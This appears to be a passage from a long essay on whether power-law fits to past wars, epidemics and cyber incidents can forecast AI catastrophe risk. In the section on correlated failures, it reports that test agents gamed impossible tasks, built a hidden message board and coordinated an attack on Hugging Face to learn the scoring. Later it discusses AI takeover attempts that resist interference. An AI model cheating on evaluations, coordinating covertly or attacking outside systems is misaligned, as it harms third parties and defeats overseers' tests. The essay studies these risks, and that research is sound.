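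Fossils of other species don't have this bias, and they suggest that a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct each year. Steinhardt doesn't extend his 1/r line to the death of everyone, but doing so would give a chance of 0.02% a year, about 200 times the fossil rate. The line therefore probably bends down well before it reaches 100%, at least for natural causes. We can't use the fossil rate to work out where it bends for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

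## The case for forecasting AI harm from past catastrophes

Many of the harms people fear from AI are familiar ones, such as epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that people could misuse AI to "accelerate existing threats or create new ones", citing biological weapons and malware among their examples. For existing threats, a forecaster can use the historical distribution as a baseline and estimate how much AI changes it.

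### AI as a multiplier

Suppose a fitted power law predicts N(x) events a year that kill at least x people. If AI makes such events k times as frequent and each one m times as deadly, the prediction becomes

k · m^a · N(x),

where a is the tail exponent. Severity enters as m^a because an event now reaches x deaths if it would have killed x/m people without AI. The table shows how much the expected number of events above a given death toll rises, using the exponents from earlier sections.

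| Hazard | a | Twice as many events | Every event twice as deadly | Every event ten times as deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | 0.53 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Epidemics | 0.62 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.38 | 2 | 2.6 | 24 |

If AI made every war ten times as deadly, the chance per century of a war on the scale of the Second World War would rise from 37% to about 79%.

This method is attractive mainly because the baseline already reflects how often people try to kill on a large scale, how often they succeed and how well others respond. Someone who thinks AI makes great wars a hundred times as likely has to explain which of these changes, and by how much. The method can also produce worrying forecasts. By Steinhardt's count, events that kill at least 1% of humanity happen at a rate of about 2% a year. If AI doubled that rate, the chance of at least one such event in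 25 years would rise from 39% to 63%.

A single multiplier works only if AI leaves the exponent unchanged. If AI sped up military decisions and made wars more likely to escalate, the exponent might fall from 0.53 to 0.43. A war would then be 2.2 times as likely to reach the toll of the Second World War and 3.3 times as likely to reach a billion battle deaths.

AI may also affect only a small part of a hazard. If people deliberately started 1% of epidemics and AI made those ten times as frequent, the total number of epidemics would rise by only 9%. The deliberate ones might be far deadlier, but nobody has deliberately caused a pandemic, so there is no recorded rate to multiply.

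### Evidence on the multiplier for biology

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of building a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025 and 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the whole workflow, so AI had no significant effect on the main endpoint.

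With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates is about 0.2 to 2.8. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). No laboratory trial with novices appears to have tested the models of 2026.

Anthropic's system card of June 2026 is more worrying, but it concerns different people and a newer model. The company says that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are the company's judgements of its own model, and the quoted claim doesn't quantify the uplift.

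Neither source estimates how much AI would multiply deaths. An attack requires someone to want to carry it out, obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it, and the death toll then depends on the disease and the response. The trial covers part of one of these steps, and even a precise result for that step would be hard to convert into a change in deaths. If an attack needed five laboratory steps and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise about fivefold. Using the low or high end of the estimated range instead of 1.4 would multiply that chance by 0.2 or about 120, respectively. AI might also reduce deaths by helping to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

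### Losses from cyber incidents

Cyber incidents are the closest technological record, because a single fault in widely copied software can hit millions of machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Copies of one AI model could fail together in a similar way.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per incident, close to the values for cyber losses that Chen and Wang collected. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) found that the tail was getting heavier, as its exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. A breach ten times as large is five times rarer if the exponent is 0.7, but only 2.3 times rarer if it is 0.37.

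As with wars, researchers disagree about which distribution fits the sizes of data breaches and how breaches have changed over time. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found in *Hype and heavy tails* that a log-normal distribution fit breach sizes well, and that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over the previous decade.

The 2016 study by Wheatley and his co-authors also shows the risk of estimating an upper limit from data. They put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected that limit to grow by half within five years. In 2017, Yahoo admitted that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated limit.

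These exponents support the idea that failures of widely used software have very heavy tails. They don't provide a baseline for deaths, because stolen records can't be converted into deaths at a fixed rate and cyber incidents have killed very few people.

### False alarms and other reference classes

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and so far they have always been wrong. Some of those predictions concerned new technologies, so a forecaster could group warnings about AI with them and ask how often such fears come true.

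Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), uses past catastrophes to forecast AI harm as part of a wider search for base rates. He collects six reference classes, which are sets of past cases that the arrival of AI more capable than humans might resemble. Five of them give an estimate of the chance of human extinction within fifty years.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
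|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Past technologies that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | almost 0 to 58.5% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

He uses his sixth class, governments and corporations, to estimate what share of humanity's resources AI might control, and gets an average of 20%. He does not derive a figure for extinction from it.

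The estimate from past technologies starts with a prior belief that gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 and averages 50%. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

1/(2n + 2).

The estimated risk is 5% when counting nine broad categories of threatening invention and 0.6% when counting about 81 separate inventions, so it depends mainly on how finely one divides the history of technology. Freitas-Groff also calculates how high the true risk could be before humanity's survival so far would be very surprising. With nine categories, a 40% risk from each would still leave a 1% chance of surviving them all.

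The choice of comparison matters even more in the first row. About half of large animal species went extinct after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk if humans are the only relevant case. But the other great apes are also intelligent and haven't caused such extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides by the eight great ape species, which gives 6%, and by 450 primate species, which gives 0.1%. In a reply to a comment on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he considers the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* as a closer comparison. He thinks our species may have caused the extinction of one out of about 18, or roughly 6%, but finds the evidence too unclear to include.

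Some of the other figures are barely relevant to extinction. The 58.5% for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The row for AI incidents is unreliable because none of the curves he tried passed a goodness-of-fit test, and the geometric mean he reports is higher than the largest estimate in the row.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of intelligent species and the next most to other proposed causes of extinction. His overall average is 3.75%, but the geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small estimates, is 0.03%. As in Grilo and Greenblatt's dispute over war curves, the result depends mostly on how the estimates are combined and how much weight the high ones get.

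The exercise is most useful for showing which beliefs lead to high or low estimates. A person who thinks AI resembles a new intelligent species should be much more worried than one who thinks it resembles a typical extinction scare. Freitas-Groff treats the estimates as a starting point, and his own final probabilities are higher.

### What small catastrophes imply about large ones

If AI catastrophes follow a power law, small ones should be far more common than large ones and usually come first. With an exponent of 0.7, there would be about 68,000 events with at least 1,000 deaths for every one that killed all 8 billion people. No AI malfunction has killed 1,000 people at once. Ten years without such an event suggests a rate below about 0.3 a year, so on the same curve, the chance of extinction would be below about 1 in 230,000 a year. This limit holds only if the rate and the curve stay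 the same as AI becomes more capable.

*The curve of AI death* proposes the power law of other disasters as a strong prior for deaths from AI, though its author suspects that the real curve could be "spikier". Grilo has used the same reasoning to challenge high estimates of the risk. He calculated that, under a power law, a 6% chance of extinction within ten years would imply a 239% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible. But the exponent he used, 1.60 from fits to war deaths, appears to be the density exponent. The correct exponent would then be 0.60 and the implied chance 24%, which is high but possible.

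Grilo also fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes. Extrapolating it gave a 0.004% chance of human extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100.

Two Metaculus forecasts show how a fit of this kind works. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause at least 1 billion dollars of damage before 2032. For a malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars of damage, they gave 25%. The calculation has four steps:

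1. Convert each probability P into an expected number of events, −ln(1 − P). This gives 1.61 events for the lower threshold and 0.29 for the higher one.
2. Find the exponent. The expected number falls by a factor of 5.6 when the death toll rises tenfold, so a is about 0.75.
3. Extend the curve from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion, which gives about 2 in a million before 2032.
4. Scale up from seven years to the 75 years before 2100, which gives 0.002%.

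Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has also shown a forecast of 75% for the first question. That raises the result to 0.006%, so a change of five percentage points in one forecast triples the estimated risk of extinction. Grilo's estimate of 0.004% lies between the two results.

The curve is based on forecasts for death tolls that differ by a factor of ten, and extrapolates by a further factor of eight million. It also assumes that AI catastrophes occur at a constant rate until 2100. It covers only part of the risk, because the questions exclude cases where people order an AI system to cause harm or fail to monitor it properly.

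The questions also mix deaths with money, which is a less obvious problem. The higher threshold is ten times the lower one in deaths but 200 times in dollars. If forecasters were thinking mainly of dollars, the exponent is only about 0.32. If each death then counts as $10 million, as in a similar question on the prediction market Manifold, the same four steps give a chance of about 4.5% by 2100, roughly 2,000 times the earlier estimate.

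Grilo suspects that even his 0.004% is too high, because he expects real tails to fall faster than a power law at the largest death tolls. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, the median yearly extinction risk across his best-fitting curves for conflicts was zero. That median has the same weakness as his earlier one for wars.

Metaculus forecasters give much higher probabilities for extreme AI catastrophes when asked about them directly than their forecasts of small AI malfunctions imply. They give a 33% chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause if that happened, or about 13% overall. The power law fitted to the malfunction forecasts gives only a 0.01% to 0.03% chance of AI killing that many people. The direct question also covers deliberate misuse, but that is unlikely to explain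 a gap of several hundred times or more.

Forecasts of smaller events are arguably more trustworthy, because those questions resolve within a few years and forecasters can learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody has a track record on extinction. But short-term forecasts can be poor too. Thinly traded markets on Manifold give a 56% chance that an AI disaster kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one kills at least 1,000. These can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The gap between the two sets of Metaculus answers means either that the forecasters greatly exaggerate the extreme risks or that they don't expect small and large AI catastrophes to lie on one curve.

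## The case that AI harm needs its own model

If small and large AI catastrophes don't lie on one curve, nobody can forecast the large ones from the small ones. Critics of extrapolation add that the curves for wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks don't apply to AI either, because a fitted tail describes only the process that produced the data. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues in *Extinction of the human species* that every route to extinction is deeply uncertain, because it would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

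### Deaths caused by machines so far

A reader commenting on Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* imagined applying the same method to AI. Someone could collect deaths from traffic and factory accidents, show that machines kill a tiny share of humanity each year, and conclude that AI, being another machine, is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. The reader thought this would wrongly put advanced AI in the same category as cars, and suspected that Grilo had made a similar mistake about future wars.

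Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly eight times the battle deaths in conflicts involving a state in 2025. The yearly total changes slowly because it sums a huge number of separate crashes, and even the worst crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people. A curve fitted to these totals would put the chance of a year with a billion deaths at practically zero. That is correct for cars, and the accident record may be a fair guide to AI that works as one part of an ordinary product. But it is no guide to systems that can make plans or act through many machines at once, because it includes nothing with those abilities.

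The analogy is weaker against Grilo's war estimate. He replied that future wars resemble past wars far more than AI resembles cars. He also agreed that his yearly risk for war, about 1 in 15 trillion, would be senselessly low for AI, and suggested comparing AI with a new species instead. But he still uses past wars and terrorist attacks to estimate the risk from wars and attacks involving AI. In *Can a war cause human extinction* he says it would take "extraordinary evidence" to give such a war a decent chance of killing everyone. Starting from his figure, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would require evidence that favours the higher risk by a factor of about 16 billion. Requiring that much evidence is reasonable only for someone who is nearly certain that wars involving AI will follow the same distribution as past wars.

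Stephen Clare doubted that even the recorded wars come from one distribution. He thinks the Second World War was so large because globalization and weapons such as machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible, and about a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900. Grilo answered that the ability to prevent damage usually grows with the ability to cause it. The area that nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962, and he sees no clear trend since 1400 in the share of humanity that conflicts kill, although weapons have become far more destructive. This is good evidence that new weapons don't automatically produce deadlier wars. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so death tolls can't show how much those weapons lengthened the tail.

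### A hazard that changes within months

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long people take to do them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. At that pace, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months, whereas Clauset's curve for wars is based on 181 years of records.

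Progress may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's study of internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

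A long-run average badly underestimates the current risk from a fast-growing hazard. Suppose the yearly rate of some AI catastrophe doubles every year and has just reached 1%. The expected number of catastrophes so far is 0.014, so there is a 98.6% chance that none has happened. Averaging that expected number over two centuries gives a rate of 0.007% a year, about 140 times lower than the current rate. If the doubling continued for another five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 36%, compared with 5% at a constant rate of 1%. Marani and colleagues could let the rate of epidemics vary because they had hundreds of epidemics to estimate it from, but there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a changing rate.

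This argument is weakest in its step from capability to harm, and even the measures of capability are hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far slower progress on real work than the benchmarks do. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

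Safeguards can improve too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the danger as a gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it, and notes that neither has an agreed measure. Trout and colleagues find that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. Their examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2026. If both trends are real, a forecast based on the number of incidents would miss the growing risk of very large losses.

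### Copies that fail together

Suppose a million copies of one AI system each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of making an error that kills one person. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people die every day, and the total rarely differs from that by more than 100. If one shared fault makes all the copies fail at once, nobody dies on 999 days out of 1,000 and a million people die on the remaining day. The average is the same in both cases. But after 100 days, there is a 90% chance that the shared fault has not yet killed anyone.

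An incident in July 2026 shows how AI agents can act together without anyone intending it. It caused no known deaths, so it is evidence about correlated behaviour, not casualties. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

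The 700 were 58% of the agents on the board but only a few per cent of all the copies launched. Many of them faced the same kind of impossible task, and they could talk to each other. One agent became a coordinator, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. These counts are approximate because the investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

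Statistically, the break-in is one event, not 700. A formula that treats each agent as an independent draw would make a coordinated attack by hundreds of them look practically impossible.

But wars and epidemics involve this kind of dependence too. Soldiers in one army attack on the same order, and the victims of an epidemic all catch copies of one pathogen. Curves fitted to whole wars or epidemics already include such effects, which is partly why their tails are so heavy. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts based on single AI incidents than against those based on wars. A developer can also apply the same repair to every copy of an AI if it notices the fault and can still reach them.

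### Harm without natural brakes

Wars exhaust the countries that fight them, and epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect. An AI system that pursued a goal against human resistance might face neither limit. In his replies, Grilo quotes Steinhardt's finding that a species can wipe out another only if it does not depend on the other to reproduce. AI systems today depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system that could provide these for itself would no longer have that reason to stop, and would have a motive to continue until nobody could interfere with it. In *How bad could a war get*, Clare and Martin question whether war deaths have an upper limit, including in wars with AI commanders or autonomous weapons.

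Attempts to take control could then either fail early and kill few people or succeed and kill nearly everyone. The successes would be dragon-kings in Sornette's sense, and the fact that no AI disaster has yet killed at least 1,000 people would no longer limit the plausible risk of extinction. Failed attempts would be better evidence. For example, after 20 failures and no successes, a success rate above 14% per attempt would be hard to believe, as long as later attempts resembled the earlier ones.

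Published scenarios don't establish that AI harm would be either minor or close to extinction, with nothing in between. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists ways in which AI could kill almost everyone, but presents them as possibilities to prevent, not as forecasts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sorted 12 scenarios for loss of control over AI by severity and by how hard they are to stop. Between minor failures and extinction, they include a class of very damaging events that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost, but they give no probabilities.

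An AI system might also have reasons to stop short of causing human extinction. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* notes that many social scientists regard war as harmful to those who fight it, which makes compromise between AI systems and people more plausible. This argument is weaker if one side is so much stronger that fighting would do it little harm. Even then, the system might have no reason to hunt down scattered survivors who posed no threat, although they could still die if it took the land and resources they needed.

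### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives the idea of a sudden jump a mathematical form. The model has a control parameter θ that varies at random and has a critical value θ_c. The parameter could stand for computing power, the intensity of attacks on the system or how independently it acts. Below θ_c the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears, the system moves to a harmful one, and the loss Y depends on how far θ has passed the critical value:

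Y = 0 if θ < θ_c, and Y = C·(θ − θ_c)^k if θ ≥ θ_c.

Here C is a constant and k measures how steeply losses rise. A loss of at least y requires θ to pass θ_c by at least (y/C)^(1/k), so

P(Y ≥ y) = P(θ − θ_c ≥ (y/C)^(1/k)).

The tail of the losses therefore follows from the tail of the control parameter.

| Control parameter beyond θ_c | Tail of the losses |
|---|---|
| has a maximum | has a maximum |
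| exponential tail with rate λ | falls as exp(−λ·(y/C)^(1/k)), eventually faster than any power law |
| power law with exponent b | power law with a = b/k |

If b and k are both 2, a is 1 and the mean loss is infinite. Perrier states as a theorem that the losses have a tail like a power law, but this follows only in the last case. He later acknowledges that other tails are possible.

The proof also assumes that the distance by which θ must pass θ_c shrinks to zero as losses get larger, whereas in the formula above it grows. If it did shrink to zero, the chance of a loss of at least y would level off at the chance of crossing θ_c as y grew. Every crossing would be a total catastrophe, and a forecaster would need to estimate only how often crossings happen. This is again the split between small and total harm, but Perrier assumes it rather than deriving it.

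His worked example doesn't produce a jump either. It uses the energy curve x³ − θx, where x is the state of the system and the critical value of θ is zero. The curve has no stable state when θ is negative. When θ is positive it has one, which moves gradually away from zero as θ increases.

The model contains no data, and nobody has identified a control parameter for real AI systems. But the model shows why past losses might be uninformative. If every system so far has stayed below θ_c, the record contains no losses from which to estimate C or k. Perrier suggests that developers look for control parameters and keep them well away from their critical values.

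### Estimates without a base rate

Sceptics reply that people have made alarming claims about earlier technologies too. *On AI Doom* cites the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the biologists who paused some research on recombinant DNA in 1974. The bomb scientists mostly stopped worrying after calculating that ignition would not happen. They could not have settled the question by counting earlier explosions, because none had been as hot. These cases are a good reason to demand a detailed mechanism before believing an alarm, but they don't justify assuming that the next technology is safe. Nobody has a calculation that settles the matter either way for AI.

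Without a base rate, an estimate has to come from scenarios whose steps are in dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even an unprecedented global disaster need not kill everyone, since people live in many places and can adapt. They set out a chain of six transitions from hazardous AI behaviour to a permanent catastrophe, including large-scale spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. They say that each transition needs its own evidence, but they don't assign probabilities. If each transition had a 50% chance once the previous one had occurred, the probability of the whole chain would be 1.6%. At 20% each it would be 0.006%, and at 80% each it would be 26%, about 4,000 times the 20% case. Other routes to the same outcome would add to the total probability.

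## What decides whether past tails carry over to AI

People who forecast AI harm from past catastrophes and people who reject such forecasts disagree mainly about how AI would affect the curve fitted to past death tolls. AI could change how often events happen (the rate), how deadly each one is (the scale), the tail exponent or the upper limit. It could also add a new kind of event that the curve doesn't cover. Multiplying the old curve's predictions by a constant is enough to correct them only if AI changes nothing but the rate or the scale.

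Clauset's fit for interstate wars shows how much the effects of these changes differ. It gives a 0.46% chance per year of a war as deadly as the Second World War, and a 0.017% chance of one with 8 billion battle deaths. The table shows how five changes would multiply the yearly chance of wars of three sizes. The changes are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Change | At least 100,000 deaths | At least 16.6 million | At least 8 billion |
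|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many wars | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every war twice as deadly | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Exponent a falls from 0.53 to 0.43 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Upper limit rises from 100 million to 8.2 billion | 1 | 1 | from zero to 0.017% a year |
| New kind of event that kills everyone once in 2,000 years on average | 1.01 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

In the row for the upper limit, any war that would exceed the limit is treated as killing exactly the limit. A lower exponent and a new kind of event have almost the same effect at 8 billion deaths, but the lower exponent would also make wars with 100,000 deaths about 30% more common. The new kind of event would barely change how often those wars occur, and neither would a higher limit. An observer who saw no change in ordinary wars could therefore rule out a doubled rate, but not the changes that matter most for extinction.

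Waiting for enough new wars to detect a change would take too long. Clauset's rate implies about 5.6 wars above his threshold every 20 years. If AI doubled that rate, a standard test would have only about a 57% chance of detecting the change after 20 years. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.43 from 0.53 would take about 74 new wars, or more than 250 years. AI incidents are far more numerous, but they aren't necessarily a better source.

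### What AI incident records measure

The power law found in the largest collection of AI incidents describes news reports per incident, not deaths. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents have a single report, the average is 4.87 and the maximum is 151. The fitted exponent is 2.53, so a ≈ 1.53 if the exponent describes the density, as is usual.

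Zhang and colleagues interpret this tail as a sign that a few incidents attract disproportionate attention. They are right, because the number of reports doesn't measure harm. A fake video of a celebrity can get far more coverage than a fatal fault in a factory robot.

Even as a measure of attention, the tail depends on how the researchers grouped the reports. They added a report to an incident only if it matched every report already there. When they let matches form chains instead, one "incident" had more than 260,000 reports. They also compared each report only with the 150 most similar ones from each of two searches, so no incident could have more than 301 reports. The largest has 151, one more than the limit for a single search, which suggests that this limit may have cut off the tail.

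News coverage is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collisions that companies must report to California. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while California's records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays barely improved it.

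The same study has severity ratings for 75 self-driving incidents, of which 96% are negligible or minor and only three, or one in 25, are substantial. These ratings alone don't establish a light tail, because the exponent also depends on how much worse a substantial incident is than the smallest one. Suppose severity follows a power law that starts at the smallest recorded incident. If the substantial category starts at ten times that severity, a is 1.4 and the mean is finite. If it starts at a hundred times, a is 0.7 and the mean is infinite. Even with the factor of ten, three incidents are so few that the 95% range for a runs from about 0.95 to 2.1.

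The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the same problem on a larger scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 of its incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. The ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown amount. Estimating a tail exponent from them requires assuming a size for each step.

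Giudici and colleagues find that environmental harm is the most "concentrated" type of harm, which could easily be mistaken for a heavy tail. Their index is high when most incidents share one rating, and it is close to its maximum for environmental harm because nearly all the incidents have the same low rating.

The incident rate is at least as uncertain as the severity. The AI Incident Database had about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and RiskNet has 45 times as many, largely because it searches far more news in two languages. A forecaster who combined one database's rate with a severity curve from the other could be wrong by a factor of 45.

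### Combining scenarios with loss estimates

Since the records contain no AI catastrophes, some researchers want to estimate losses from imagined ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a practice in terrorism insurance. In its 2024 data request, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but insurers could work out which of their policies covered buildings and workers in the affected area.

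Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI:

1. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the first group, estimate the probability of each scenario and the losses it would cause.
3. Decision-makers combine these estimates into an overall distribution of losses.
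4. The groups repeat the process, so that more of the possible events move from "unimagined" to "imagined".

Their starting model for the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_{N(t)},

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes, which arrive at a constant average rate, and each Z is the loss from one of them. This is the same combination of a rate and a severity distribution that Clauset's war forecast uses. Their simplest example gives Z an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, and they later move to a more general model. The scenarios have to supply the real tail.

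The procedure's main advantage is that it can include events with no precedent. Inferring future risks only from past experience is a mistake that Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. They also argue that the procedure can restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters have to assign a probability to each specific scenario instead of to a vague fear.

But when the tail is heavy, most of the expected loss may come from the scenario that people are most likely to miss. Suppose the first group writes two scenarios, one with a 1% yearly chance of a 10 billion dollar loss and one with a 0.1% chance of a 1 trillion dollar loss. The expected loss is 1.1 billion dollars a year. A third scenario with a 0.01% chance of a 50 trillion dollar loss would raise it to 6.1 billion, so an estimate that misses this scenario is less than a fifth of what it should be. Underwriters also have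 no claims data for any of the three, so a precise probability from them may be little better than a guess.

Insurers have reasons to worry that the tail is getting thicker. Trout and colleagues attribute the apparent rise in the largest losses to AI agents' capabilities improving faster than their reliability. More than 80% of deployments also depend on three AI model providers, so one defect could cause losses for a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Pooling their risks would then give little protection.

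The rise in the size of the worst incidents is, by itself, weak evidence that very large losses are likely, because the largest value in a sample grows with the sample size. For n events from a power law with tail exponent a, it grows roughly as n^(1/a). Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents had also quadrupled and a were 0.7, the largest loss in a year would typically be about seven times as large, without any change in the tail. The dependence on three providers is a better reason to expect very large losses, because it is a specific way for many small failures to become one large one.

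Trout and colleagues think actuarial models will always lag behind AI, because its abilities change faster than insurers can collect claims data. They suggest pricing policies partly on tests of how well an AI system performs, much as insurers use simulated break-ins to judge a company's computer security. Insurers can repeat such tests on every new model, but the tests mostly measure how often a system fails rather than how much damage the worst failure would do.

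A workshop of 22 experts looked for weak points in models of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The resulting error can be large. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.03% when the steps are independent, but 20% if the same systems always succeed or fail at all five. Modelling the dependence is hard because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to consider.

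The experts also criticised models of one fixed attack against one fixed defence, since both sides adapt within months. They thought many models give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover few scenarios. A lower bound can help someone compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

One method in the paper starts from historical data on attacks and estimates how much AI adds to their frequency, chance of success and damage. According to the paper, data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers come to use it routinely. The historical curve will then rest on increasingly old data, and researchers will have to estimate AI's contribution from experiments with volunteers. This problem affects any forecast that multiplies a historical rate.

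The most basic problem is that nobody can check these models against outcomes, and Jackson and colleagues say even near misses are poorly documented. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and seeing where the results match. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but rank the same safeguards first, and that shared ranking would be enough for some decisions. Similar estimates of the size of the tail would be less reassuring, because the models could share a mistaken assumption.

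### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The simplest improvement would be to record the severity of each AI incident in deaths or money. With about 50 incidents above a threshold, the standard error of an exponent near 0.7 would be about 0.1, although distinguishing a power law from a log-normal would take many more incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by events with more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage, and databases could use the same units for smaller incidents. They would need a rule for counting indirect financial losses, since Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about 100 billion dollars in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

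Researchers also need to know how much people use each kind of system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving cars in the United States had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The cars drove about 3.3 times as many miles in 2025 as in 2024. The number of incidents therefore almost doubled while the risk per mile fell by more than 40%, so someone who saw only the count could wrongly conclude that the cars were getting more dangerous.

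Few other uses of AI have such a clear measure of exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to measure it by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. Risk per mile or per user also leaves out shared faults, which could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

Forecasts for several sizes of event would test the exponent. Suppose two forecasters both expect one AI incident a year that kills at least 10 people, but one thinks the exponent a is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 1.5. Counting only the total number of these incidents couldn't show which exponent is right, because both forecasters expect the same total. But over ten years, the first expects about 3.2 incidents with at least 100 deaths and the second about 0.3. If three of these larger incidents occurred, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by a factor of 58. If none occurred, it would favour the second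 by a factor of 17.

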